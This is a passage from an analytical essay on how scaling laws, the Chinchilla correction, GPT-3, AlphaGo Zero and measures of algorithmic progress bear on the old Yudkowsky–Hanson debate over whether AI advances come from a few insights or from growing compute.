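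With the number of weights held fixed, a network's shape had little effect on its loss. The team varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect. A network with six very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Under the formula, a model needs nearly 50 percent more weights to lower its loss by 3 percent, but that is still a small effect for such a large change in depth.

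The same team trained LSTMs on the same data, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of weights, but they predicted later tokens less well. A likely reason is that an LSTM's hidden state can hold only a limited amount of information. Comparing models by number of weights also understates the transformers' advantage, because it ignores how slowly LSTMs train.

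### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion weights and 570 gigabytes of training text. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, GPT-3 has the same decoder architecture as GPT-2 except for its attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens each layer can use.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, lists eight versions of the model, from one with 12 layers and 125 million weights to one with 96 layers and 175 billion weights. Each trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so the largest version needed about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 14,000 times as much as the big transformer of 2017.

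The most surprising new ability was few-shot learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples in its input. Given three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, GPT-3 would usually continue with the French translation. None of its weights changed. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this behavior as mostly absent in GPT-2. On some tests GPT-3 beat models trained specially for the task with far more examples, though not on SuperGLUE or SQuAD2, two standard tests of language understanding. Across 42 benchmarks, average accuracy rose with the number of weights, and it rose faster when the input included examples. All eight versions trained on the same number of tokens, so more data can't explain why the larger ones did better.

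*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop where participants found it remarkable that the models' abilities came merely from greater size and more data. One said the steady growth in ability "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". But the regularity was in the loss, and Kaplan's team had warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Their formula could not have predicted that few-shot translation would become useful somewhere between 1.5 and 175 billion weights.

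### The scaling hypothesis

The fullest argument for scale is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen began after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. According to the strong form of the hypothesis, once researchers find an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behavior would then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks and so much data.

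Branwen explained why predicting text might be enough by describing the order in which a model learns. It quickly learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together. Each step lowers the loss, and the remaining errors are harder to remove. For example, a sentence might say that Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. By Branwen's illustrative estimate, a model that always gets the pronoun right beats one that guesses by less than 0.02 bits per character, a tiny part of the total error, yet no human reader would miss the mistake. Branwen argued that the last few tenths of a bit between a model and a person must consist largely of such things as logic, cause and effect, and other people's intentions, so a model that closed the gap would have had to learn them.

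Branwen had not always found this convincing. Nothing guaranteed that a real network would learn to reason instead of storing more and more surface facts, or that there was enough text in the world to teach it to reason. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he recalled reading Moravec in the 2000s and thinking it absurd that buying computers would produce the right algorithm, because he believed algorithms took deep insight. He came to see GPT-3 as the crucial test, since a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 should have been unimpressive if scaling didn't work.

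GPT-3 was a fair test of the scaling view, because its results could have contradicted that view. But OpenAI varied the transformer's size and kept its design almost fixed, so the results show that scaling up a transformer works and are little evidence of how a different design would have performed.

Branwen counted Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever among the few who had believed in scale early. Amodei was then a research leader at OpenAI, and the scaling-law paper credits him with guiding the project. Branwen thought Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had the machines, money and people to build GPT-3 first but did not share this belief. DeepMind expected to invent the parts of a mind one by one and to use large computers mainly to search for the right algorithms.

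Yudkowsky also credited Amodei with something like an advance prediction, but his account and Branwen's are both second-hand, and neither gives a dated forecast, so it is hard to tell how specific Amodei's bet on compute and data was. OpenAI's spending is better evidence that people there believed in the bet. Branwen put the cost of GPT-3's training run at about $5 million.

### The Chinchilla correction

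Kaplan's team had also worked out how best to use a given amount of compute. A company with ten times as much compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Other companies followed this approach. Jurassic-1, with 178 billion weights, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3. MT-NLG, with 530 billion weights, was trained on 270 billion tokens.

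In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed that Kaplan had overestimated how fast model size should grow with compute. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights. In one experiment, they chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. Each budget has a best size, because a model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large runs out of compute before it has seen enough text. They found that the best size grows as compute to the power 0.49, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. Two other methods gave 0.50 and 0.46, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

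One of those methods fits a formula with a separate term for each source of error:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the cost of having a limited number of weights, and the third is the cost of limited training. Compute is about 6ND, so with a fixed budget, a model that is 1 percent larger gets about 1 percent fewer tokens. At the best split, this exchange leaves the loss unchanged, which means that αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to weights is

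D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

and it is the same for every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the numbers: if α is about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A, the best ratio is 20 tokens per weight. GPT-3 had 1.7 and Gopher 1.1.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps. The steps usually shrink almost to nothing by the end of training, which lowers the loss further. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for all its models and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through, while the steps were still large. This made short runs look worse than they were. Small budgets therefore seemed to favor small models trained for longer, and the best model size seemed to rise more steeply with budget than it really did. Kaplan's team had tested various schedules on a model with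 3 million weights and concluded that the choice hardly mattered, as long as the steps shrank at the end.

DeepMind checked its result by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and MT-NLG on a wide range of tasks and took less compute to run. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other teams also found that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, although one found that the best number of tokens per weight is lower when the data is better.

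The correction was a simple idea that improved results without extra compute or a new architecture, and researchers have since tried to measure its share of overall progress. This partly supports people who stress ideas. But the work took 22 authors and hundreds of training runs, and nobody could have found the correction by thinking alone. Kaplan's team had thought carefully about the same question and reached the wrong answer, partly because most of its runs used much smaller models.

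### Three claims about ideas and scale

The view that ideas mattered only through scale combines three claims: that the ideas were useless until computers were powerful enough, that almost any idea would have worked with enough compute, and, more modestly, that a good idea is valuable because it lets a network use more compute. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* contains all three. It quotes Sutskever as saying that "the ideas were all there" and that the field lacked data, compute and conviction. Branwen adds that recurrent networks would probably have worked too. But his definition of the strong hypothesis requires researchers to find "a scalable architecture", which would be unnecessary if almost any architecture worked.

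Backpropagation's long wait for faster computers is good evidence that ideas can be nearly useless without compute. Branwen quotes Peter Norvig's account of a similar failure. As a student at Berkeley in about 1981, Norvig heard Hinton speak on neural networks and built one with some friends. They ran it on a real problem for about two days, but it never settled on an answer, so they gave up. Branwen estimates that a 2020 graphics card could do the same amount of calculation in under a millisecond. More computing might not have made Norvig's network work, since it could also have had bad starting weights, but at two days per attempt he and his friends had little chance of finding out. Branwen also says that something like residual networks appeared in 1988 and worked, but only on networks too small to be useful.

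"Useless" is still too strong, because Karpathy's experiment with LeCun's 1989 network showed that some later ideas would have helped at once. Branwen also argues that the owners of supercomputers could have made progress in the 1990s if any of them had tried. The fastest machine of 1999 ran at about two trillion operations per second. At full speed, it could have done the calculations needed to train AlexNet in four days, although the training dataset, ImageNet, did not exist yet. Training GPT-3 would have taken about 5,000 years. A lack of conviction may therefore have delayed image recognition, but it can't explain why nobody built GPT-3 in 1999.

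The claim that almost any idea would have worked has weaker support. Branwen points out that several very different designs for generating images all do well with enough graphics cards. Kaplan's team found that a transformer's shape hardly matters, and that a transformer that reuses its weights in successive layers does only slightly worse than a standard one with the same compute. But both of the team's results compare only transformers, which all have attention and residual connections. When the team tried the LSTM, a design without attention, it did worse than transformers on the later parts of a passage. GPT-3 became famous for few-shot learning, which depends on using examples from earlier in the input, so the LSTM was probably poorly suited to it.

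Branwen qualifies his comment about recurrent networks by saying that large ones cost much more to train and are harder to engineer. The xLSTM later did well, but it is a substantial redesign that took years of work. Its success is therefore evidence that several ideas could have worked, but not that almost any idea would have.

The more modest claim, that ideas are valuable because they let networks use more compute, fits the history best. Suppose two designs do equally well with a small amount of compute. As the compute C grows, the old design's loss falls in proportion to C^−0.04 and the new design's in proportion to C^−0.05. When the new design has 10,000 times the starting compute, the old one needs ten times as much compute as the new one to match it. At 100 million times the starting compute, the old one needs a hundred times as much. The new idea and compute are what economists call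 complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable.

Residual connections helped deep networks far more than shallow ones. Rectified linear units and the transformer's parallel training let researchers train larger networks in the same time. Other ideas are more like substitutes for hardware. If an idea halves the compute needed at every scale, a company without it can get the same result by buying twice as many chips.

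If ideas and scale are complements, it makes little sense to credit the advances to one or the other. As Yudkowsky said in 2008, a large computer running a poor design wastes much of its power. But a small team with a better design and a small computer might see almost no benefit from the design and reasonably abandon it. This undermines the insight model's claim that hardware is secondary.

### Scaling laws as an insight

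A defender of the insight model can reply that the scaling law was itself a key insight. The law fits on one line, and the paper that reported it had ten authors, two of whom led the work. Branwen described OpenAI as betting on an important truth that was still a secret, and Sutskever said conviction was the missing piece. In October 2020, five months after GPT-3, Branwen noted that nobody else had trained a comparable model with even a tenth as many weights.

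This reply is partly persuasive, because believing in scale before others did gave a fairly small organization an advantage over much richer ones. But the advantage was temporary. Jurassic-1 and Gopher, both larger than GPT-3, appeared in 2021, and DeepMind corrected OpenAI's formula in 2022. The discovery was also not entirely OpenAI's. Kaplan and colleagues cite 2001 work on power laws for data, and describe a 2017 study by Joel Hestness and eight others at the Chinese company Baidu as perhaps the closest to their own. Branwen thinks the 2017 study should have been the most important paper of that year, but says most people were too busy discussing transformers and AlphaZero, a game-playing program, to notice.

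Anyone who makes this reply also concedes most of what was in dispute. The scaling law implies that developers should spend more on compute and data, which the insight model treats as secondary. To do this, OpenAI had to create a for-profit company and raise money from investors. One participant in the GPT-3 workshop compared such projects to particle accelerators, which need many people with different skills. If the discovery that progress depends on scale counts as evidence for the insight model, it is hard to imagine a history that would count against it. The scaling law passes the "simple" and "small group" tests, but it is not "explanatory", since its discoverers did not know why it held.

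### Yudkowsky on GPT-3

Yudkowsky discussed this evidence in late 2021, in a written debate with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo about how abruptly general AI would arrive. Ngo asked whether GPT-3 favored the views of Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, who expected more gradual progress. Yudkowsky answered that it was "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", because Dario Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. He thought Amodei's view was close to Christiano's. Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted between 2008 and 2015 what AI would be able to do before it became general. Yudkowsky could not think of any such prediction, and said that he could not foresee such things from his model.

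Despite his concession, GPT-3 did not persuade him that anyone could get human-level performance by extending the same architecture to 3 × 10^14 weights, about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, and training it on 10^13 samples. He said he had specific ideas about how to reach general AI by means other than adding layers, but he would not describe them because he thought publishing a correct theory would be dangerous. Outsiders therefore can't check whether those ideas were any good. His doubt about scaling up GPT-3 is also hard to test, because later models differ from it in training methods as well as size.

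Yudkowsky came closer to the scaling advocates in another remark. Ngo had pointed out that it was hard to make a trained network use more compute when it runs. Yudkowsky replied that if an architecture has trouble using more compute, people are likely to invent a better one for that reason, plausibly before anyone could reach general intelligence by scaling. He treated the ability to use compute as a mark of a good design, much as Sutton had. But he still expected the field to need new designs before it reached general AI, while Branwen thought it might already have one that was good enough.

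## How the old debate was scored, 2017 to 2023

Yudkowsky's partial concession over GPT-3 was one episode in a long argument about who had won his debate with Hanson. The argument intensified in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky said the result supported his side. Later reviewers mostly sided with Hanson, though seldom on every point.

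### How AlphaGo Zero worked

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned from expert games, then improved by playing against themselves. In March 2016, a version called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor that started with random weights and knowledge of the rules.

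AlphaGo Zero has a single network. Given a position, it produces a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. To choose a move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations of the game. At each step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move, and U is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little attention:

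U = c × P × √(total visits)/(1 + N)

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the simulations have visited it, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the simulations have visited the position's moves 100 times in total. A move with P = 0.5 and 80 visits gets a bonus of 0.5 × 10/81 = 0.06, while one with P = 0.2 and three visits gets 0.2 × 10/4 = 0.5. The search will try the second move next unless the first has an average value at least 0.44 higher.

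The moves that the search visits most are usually better than the ones the network would have picked alone, so the program trains the network on them. It plays both sides of a game to the end, then shifts the network's move probabilities toward the search's choices and its value estimates toward the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which provides better examples for the next round.

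The first version trained for three days on 4.9 million of its own games. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 in a match after 72 hours. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. The table gives DeepMind's ratings on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. A tensor processing unit (TPU) is a Google chip designed for neural networks.

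| Program | Learned from human games | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Silver and colleagues also measured what the network's design contributed. AlphaGo Lee had used plain convolutional networks, one to choose moves and another to judge positions. The team trained four networks on the same games, one for each combination of plain or residual layers and separate or combined tasks, and tested each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Residual layers raised the rating by more than 600 points, and combining the tasks added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97 percent of games.

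The residual networks were also deeper, with about 40 convolutional layers compared with 12, so the first figure reflects the combined effect of depth and residual connections. But He's team had shown that plain networks perform worse at such depths, so the extra layers would probably have been useless without the connections. Within two years, another company was using this idea from photograph recognition to greatly improve its Go program.

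### Yudkowsky's claim of vindication

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind had thrown away centuries of human Go knowledge and ended up with a stronger program. As he understood Hanson, such knowledge was supposed to keep an AI from gaining ability quickly. Hanson had also expected a market of companies to supply many specialized components, which would keep any one laboratory from getting far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero had few parts, and one laboratory had built it. Finally, Go programs had gone in about two years from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all humans, without any AI redesigning itself.

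Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He concluded that reality was even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. AlphaGo's progress can support his general view, but it does little to show that he forecasts well, because he bet against it.

DeepMind's ratings support part of his argument. AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. Master was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Zero was only 327 points stronger than Master, and some of that gap may have come from differences in training time. So most of the improvement came from a better design and learning method, as Yudkowsky would expect, and human knowledge was only a mild handicap.

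His post is less convincing on hardware. He begins by noting that AlphaGo Zero uses four TPUs, but that is only the number it needed to play. The blog analysis *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) estimates that it needed about 2,000 to learn, a figure confirmed by Aja Huang, one of the program's designers. Five million games of 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds per move, would take almost 6,000 days, and DeepMind played them in three. A team with the same idea but only four TPUs would have needed about four years. Calculation also mattered a great deal during play, because the network had a rating of only 3,055 when it chose moves without searching.

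The method spread quickly. Later that October, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, a free program based on DeepMind's paper. Repeating the training was harder. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which presents another public version of the method, describes thousands of TPUs as out of reach for most researchers and criticizes DeepMind for releasing neither its code nor its trained models. Yudkowsky had suggested that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's chips or DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas such as residual networks. Others wrote working versions quickly, which suggests that DeepMind's lead came more from chips than from skill.

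### Hanson's replies

After an earlier AlphaGo success, Hanson had answered a similar claim by comparing a Go program to one company's product, which a small, secretive team can often improve a great deal. He thought general AI was more like a nation, because it would need to be competent at nearly all the mental work in an economy. A nation's growth comes from the innovations of a great many companies, and no single one makes much difference.

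In 2017 he conceded that architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool for a specific task. Computer science already had many such tools that outperform people, such as those for sorting lists and fitting lines to data. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another tool but saw no sign that it was the last one anyone would need.

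Hanson also fairly stated the opposing view, that a few obvious combinations of simple tools might eventually be enough for almost any task. The team that found the last tool could then pull far ahead of everyone else. He disagreed but thought neither view was easy to prove wrong.

Hanson's point about Go is sound. The rules are exact, so a computer can generate millions of games and know who won each one, which it can't do for experiments in biology. But the reply makes his position hard to test. Yudkowsky complained on a podcast that Hanson could always say that today's systems are narrow and that things will change once they become general, and asked what would change his mind "short of the world actually ending."

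One reader who leaned toward Hanson offered an answer in 2017: a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. GPT-3 fits that description quite well, since it had almost the same design as GPT-2 but a much wider range of abilities. This is a problem for Hanson's expectation that breadth requires complicated combinations of parts. But GPT-3's abilities depended on a huge amount of human writing, which is the accumulated content Hanson had stressed.

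### Testing lumpiness with citations

In 2018 Hanson added a statistical argument. He thought one large advance in AI, like one large earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of how often such events happen. Two in a row would be a stronger reason to change that estimate.

Suppose, for illustration, that Hanson thinks one advance in 100 is very large, and Yudkowsky thinks two in 100 are. Among 100 advances, the chance of at least one very large one is 63 percent on Hanson's view and 87 percent on Yudkowsky's. Seeing at least one therefore shifts the odds toward Yudkowsky's view by a factor of only 1.4. If the next two advances were both very large, that would shift the odds by a factor of four.

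Hanson then proposed a test. Larger advances should attract more citations from later papers, so if progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, a few papers should have an unusually large share of the field's citations. To compare fields, researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 100 citations in a field that averages 10 counts the same as one with 500 in a field that averages 50. Earlier studies had found that the resulting distributions are almost the same in most disciplines, and Hanson predicted that recent machine learning would be much like the rest.

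Hanson soon noticed a weakness in the citation evidence, since papers might earn citations according to their rank within a field rather than the absolute size of their contribution. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations in every field, even if it was a breakthrough in one and a small refinement in another. He thought this unlikely but suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant.

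Citations also track credit and convenience. Linnainmaa's thesis had almost none for decades, while people cite a popular dataset or software library whenever they use it. An insight that a company keeps secret gets no citations, which leaves a serious gap in any citation-based test of Yudkowsky's view.

One of Hanson's readers raised a deeper problem, which is that a series of small contributions can end in one sudden jump in ability, and citations would show only the contributions. The reader's example was the first atomic bomb. None of the many improvements behind it produced any explosion alone, but together they took the yield from zero to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT.

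Nobody appears to have published the test for machine learning in the form Hanson proposed. A more direct test is to measure how much each change improves a program. Another reader described such measurements for Arimaa, a board game that had long been difficult for computers. The winning program had gained about 400 Elo points in a year, with about 80 each from a couple of changes, 25 to 35 each from a few more, and the rest from many small ones. That is close to the pattern Hanson expected. In AlphaGo Zero, two changes to the network each added about 600 points. Two programs are far too few to settle anything, but they suggest that lumpiness can differ a lot even between board games.

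### Christiano on prototypes and industries

Paul Christiano took up the same evidence in September 2021, in a written conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, to estimate how far AlphaGo Zero had been ahead of the trend. DeepMind rated it about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and earlier programs had improved by about 200 points a year. That was 16 years of ordinary progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for faster hardware during play and some more because self-play tends to exaggerate rating differences. His first estimate had been about five or six years, but he ended up at "probably 10 years ahead."

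That was a considerable concession to Yudkowsky, but Christiano thought such a leap was possible because so few people had been working on Go. In his view, innovations start small and seldom have much impact until many people invest in improving them, and by then they have become industries, which progress more predictably. He described AlexNet as a prototype that quickly changed people's opinions. By 2021, he thought, new ideas in deep learning increasingly helped no more than a modest increase in model size.

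Yudkowsky replied with the examples of the Wright brothers' airplane and the atomic bomb. Christiano answered that airplanes had to improve a lot before they mattered, and that an industry made those improvements. He accepted the bomb as an extreme case, but said that it took years and tens of billions of dollars to build, and that the country that built it accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions.

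Christiano allowed that a small group could find an important idea, but he doubted that its first working version would transform the world before large organizations had spent years improving it. The transformer fits his account, because getting from the first version to GPT-3 took three years and vastly more compute. Yudkowsky expected general AI to break this pattern. He compared it to an artificial bacterium, which would have little effect with 95 percent of what it needed to reproduce and an enormous effect once it had everything.

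In a later part of the conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger questioned what past innovations could show about this, arguing that the history of airplanes has no influence on whether there is an algorithm that can do science as well as a person on modest hardware. That is correct, but the insight model also claims that one team will find the algorithm in a single step, well ahead of everyone else. The history of technology is relevant to that second claim, which Christiano's argument was mainly about.

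### Two verdicts from 2022 and 2023

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed Yudkowsky's record in 2022. He thought Hanson's general emphasis on compute and content was more accurate, but he didn't think Hanson had done well overall, because Hanson had been enthusiastic about Cyc and systems with many separate modules. Garfinkel found it hard to defend the idea that a team in a basement with mid-2000s computers could have found some deep insights and built a world-changing AI. He also concluded, more narrowly, that Yudkowsky's arguments had never justified much confidence in that scenario. That conclusion is easier to support, because nobody can prove that the required insights don't exist.

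*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) goes through the debate claim by claim. For each claim, the reviewer asks whether someone who had believed Hanson would have been more surprised by what happened than someone who had believed Yudkowsky.

| Question | Who did better | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky | The best AI systems have no need of its hand-entered facts |
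| Would AI come before simulated brains? | Yudkowsky, slightly | AI has advanced far more, but both men were very unsure of the dates |
| Can AI systems share what they have learned? | Hanson | Developers routinely reuse a network trained for one task in another |
| Do improvements spread between projects? | Hanson | A better transformer helps with speech, images and text |
| Do algorithms matter much more than compute? | Hanson | Progress depended on rapidly growing compute |
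| Is human knowledge unimportant? | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but language models need a great deal of human text |
| Are a few insights enough? | Depends on the meaning | Development was gradual, but the designs are fairly simple |

The reviewer's case on sharing is strong. Yudkowsky had argued that even two AIs with the same design would, in effect, form concepts in different languages. Yet developers can sometimes average the weights of two image generators that started from the same network and get a working combination of both. People do this sharing, not the AIs, but the technical barrier Yudkowsky expected turned out to be low.

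The reviewer quotes Yudkowsky's 2021 defense on compute. Yudkowsky agreed that many interesting results had come from enormous amounts of compute but attributed this to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than to computer science itself. That may be true, but almost no evidence could count against a claim defended this way. If smarter people could have built general AI on a 2008 desktop, the failure of actual researchers to do so is little evidence of what the desktop could do. Their failure does count against the forecast, because they were always the ones who would do the work.

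Yudkowsky also said later that he had argued in the debate for simple architectures generalizing widely. The reviewer searched the text for the example Yudkowsky remembered, about humans designing cars without a brain area for car design, and did not find it. The closest passages predict that human-level AI would be able to learn many kinds of work, but not that its design would be simple.

### The 2023 bet on a simpler GPT-4

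The row about insights drew the most disagreement. The reviewer thought progress looked much more like Hanson's many small steps and cited an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to about a hundred little things. A commenter objected that the transformer's key insight was very simple and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in compute and the engineering needed to use that compute. The commenter added that the first system to reach a new level is often full of awkward fixes that developers later remove.

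The commenter offered to bet that within two to three years, a system with extremely simple source code would match GPT-4's performance and compute efficiency, and would differ from GPT-3 by at most two concrete insights. That put the deadline between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

The performance condition was met early. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, whose weights anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, R1 matched OpenAI's o1, which came well after GPT-4 and had led Epoch AI's index of model ability for about three months. Developers have continued to release open models since, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026.

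DeepSeek almost certainly met the efficiency condition too. R1 was built on DeepSeek V3, which Epoch AI says took a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best open model. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but V3 would fail the condition only if GPT-4 had taken less than a tenth as much as Llama 3, which is very unlikely. General progress had made this part of the bet easy. The 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. Over two years, that is an eight- to sixteenfold reduction.

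The commenter did worse on the number of insights. Epoch AI credits V3's efficiency to three techniques:

- a compressed form of attention that stores less information about earlier tokens
- improvements to mixture of experts, in which only a few of many small networks process each token
- training the model to predict several tokens ahead

GPT-3 had none of these and didn't use mixture of experts. DeepSeek also benefited from the Chinchilla correction and used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1. That makes at least five differences, not counting improvements in data and software.

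Llama 3 is a better example for the commenter. Meta stayed close to the standard transformer and relied mostly on more and better data and a larger training run. Someone who counts only large changes could describe Llama 3 as GPT-3 with more data and some training on human preferences. But Llama 3 used ten times as much compute as V3, and without a figure for GPT-4, nobody can confirm that it met the efficiency condition.

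On balance, the commenter was right that a GPT-4-level model could have a fairly simple design, but wrong about the count for the efficient models that most clearly met the other conditions. Altman's claim of a hundred little things isn't fully supported either. Epoch AI named only three techniques, but it chose them to explain changes in architecture, so its list leaves out most of the small adjustments he had in mind.

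### Different tests, different winners

Almost nobody now disputes claims such as Cyc's failure, so one reader of the 2023 review was too harsh on them in remarking that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out, it may have been astrology all along. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because different judges applied different tests from the list of six.

| Judge | Tests that carried the most weight | Conclusion |
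|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | Simple, lead | Favors Yudkowsky |
| Hanson, 2017–2018 | Few | One advance proves little |
| Christiano, 2021 | Few, lead | Early versions rarely have a large impact |
| Garfinkel, 2022 | Small group, missing piece | Hanson closer on compute and content |
| *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 2023 | Few, missing piece, lead | Hanson somewhat better |
| The 2023 commenter | Few, simple | Yudkowsky closer on design |

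Several of these conclusions are compatible. A language model can have a short, elegant design, as Yudkowsky's defenders stress, and still depend on huge amounts of compute and human text, as Hanson's defenders stress. The judges disagree more directly about "few", because they count different things. The basic design has changed only a handful of times since 2017, but the count rises to hundreds if it includes choices of data, training settings and software improvements, which can also matter a great deal to the result. To agree on a number, the judges would have to measure how much each change contributed.

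The evidence on "lead" has also become more mixed since Yudkowsky wrote about AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, and the model stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for even a third as long. A year is longer than Hanson's picture of constant leaks might suggest, but OpenAI's rivals caught up without seeing the design.

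## Measuring what each idea was worth, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020 researchers have tried to measure how much each idea contributed by working out how much training compute it saves.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a new activation function lets a network reach a given loss with half the FLOP, its gain is 2. The 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy was measured this way.

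Researchers usually assume that gains multiply, so they compare them by their logarithms. If one idea gives a tenfold gain and another gives a thousandfold gain, together they give a 10,000-fold gain, or four factors of ten. The first idea accounts for one of those four factors, so it gets 25 percent of the credit, and the second gets 75 percent.

Using a single number also assumes that an idea cuts compute by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss, the new one needs C/f(C).

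Their own measurements provide a worked example. They trained small LSTMs and small transformers to predict web text, and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The transformer's larger constant raises its loss, but its larger exponent makes that loss fall faster as compute grows. With 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM reaches a loss of 1.9 + 3.36 = 5.26. The transformer matches this when C^0.093 = 86.2/3.36 = 25.6, which gives C = 1.4 × 10^15, so the gain is about a sevenfold reduction in compute. The same calculation for larger budgets gives the following results.

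| LSTM compute (FLOP) | Loss | Transformer compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7.1 |
| 10^17 | 4.78 | 7.4 × 10^15 | 13.5 |
| 10^18 | 4.37 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 25.8 |
| 10^23 | 3.04 | 1.55 × 10^20 | 645 |

The gain is scale-dependent, growing by a factor of 1.9 with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The last row only illustrates the arithmetic, because it extends the curves far beyond any network that Gundlach's team trained. The curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better design.

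### The 22,000-fold estimate

Most discussions of the subject start from a figure in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues collected published results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on an older standard collection of text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each year multiplies a model's effective size and effective data by constant factors. The formula treats a 2020 network as larger than a 2015 network with the same number of weights, and they used the difference to measure algorithmic progress.

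By this method, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions of the formula gave a slightly shorter halving time of 7.8 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolated that the compute needed fell about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The compute developers used grew about a millionfold over the same period, so even by this estimate hardware and spending contributed more than algorithms.

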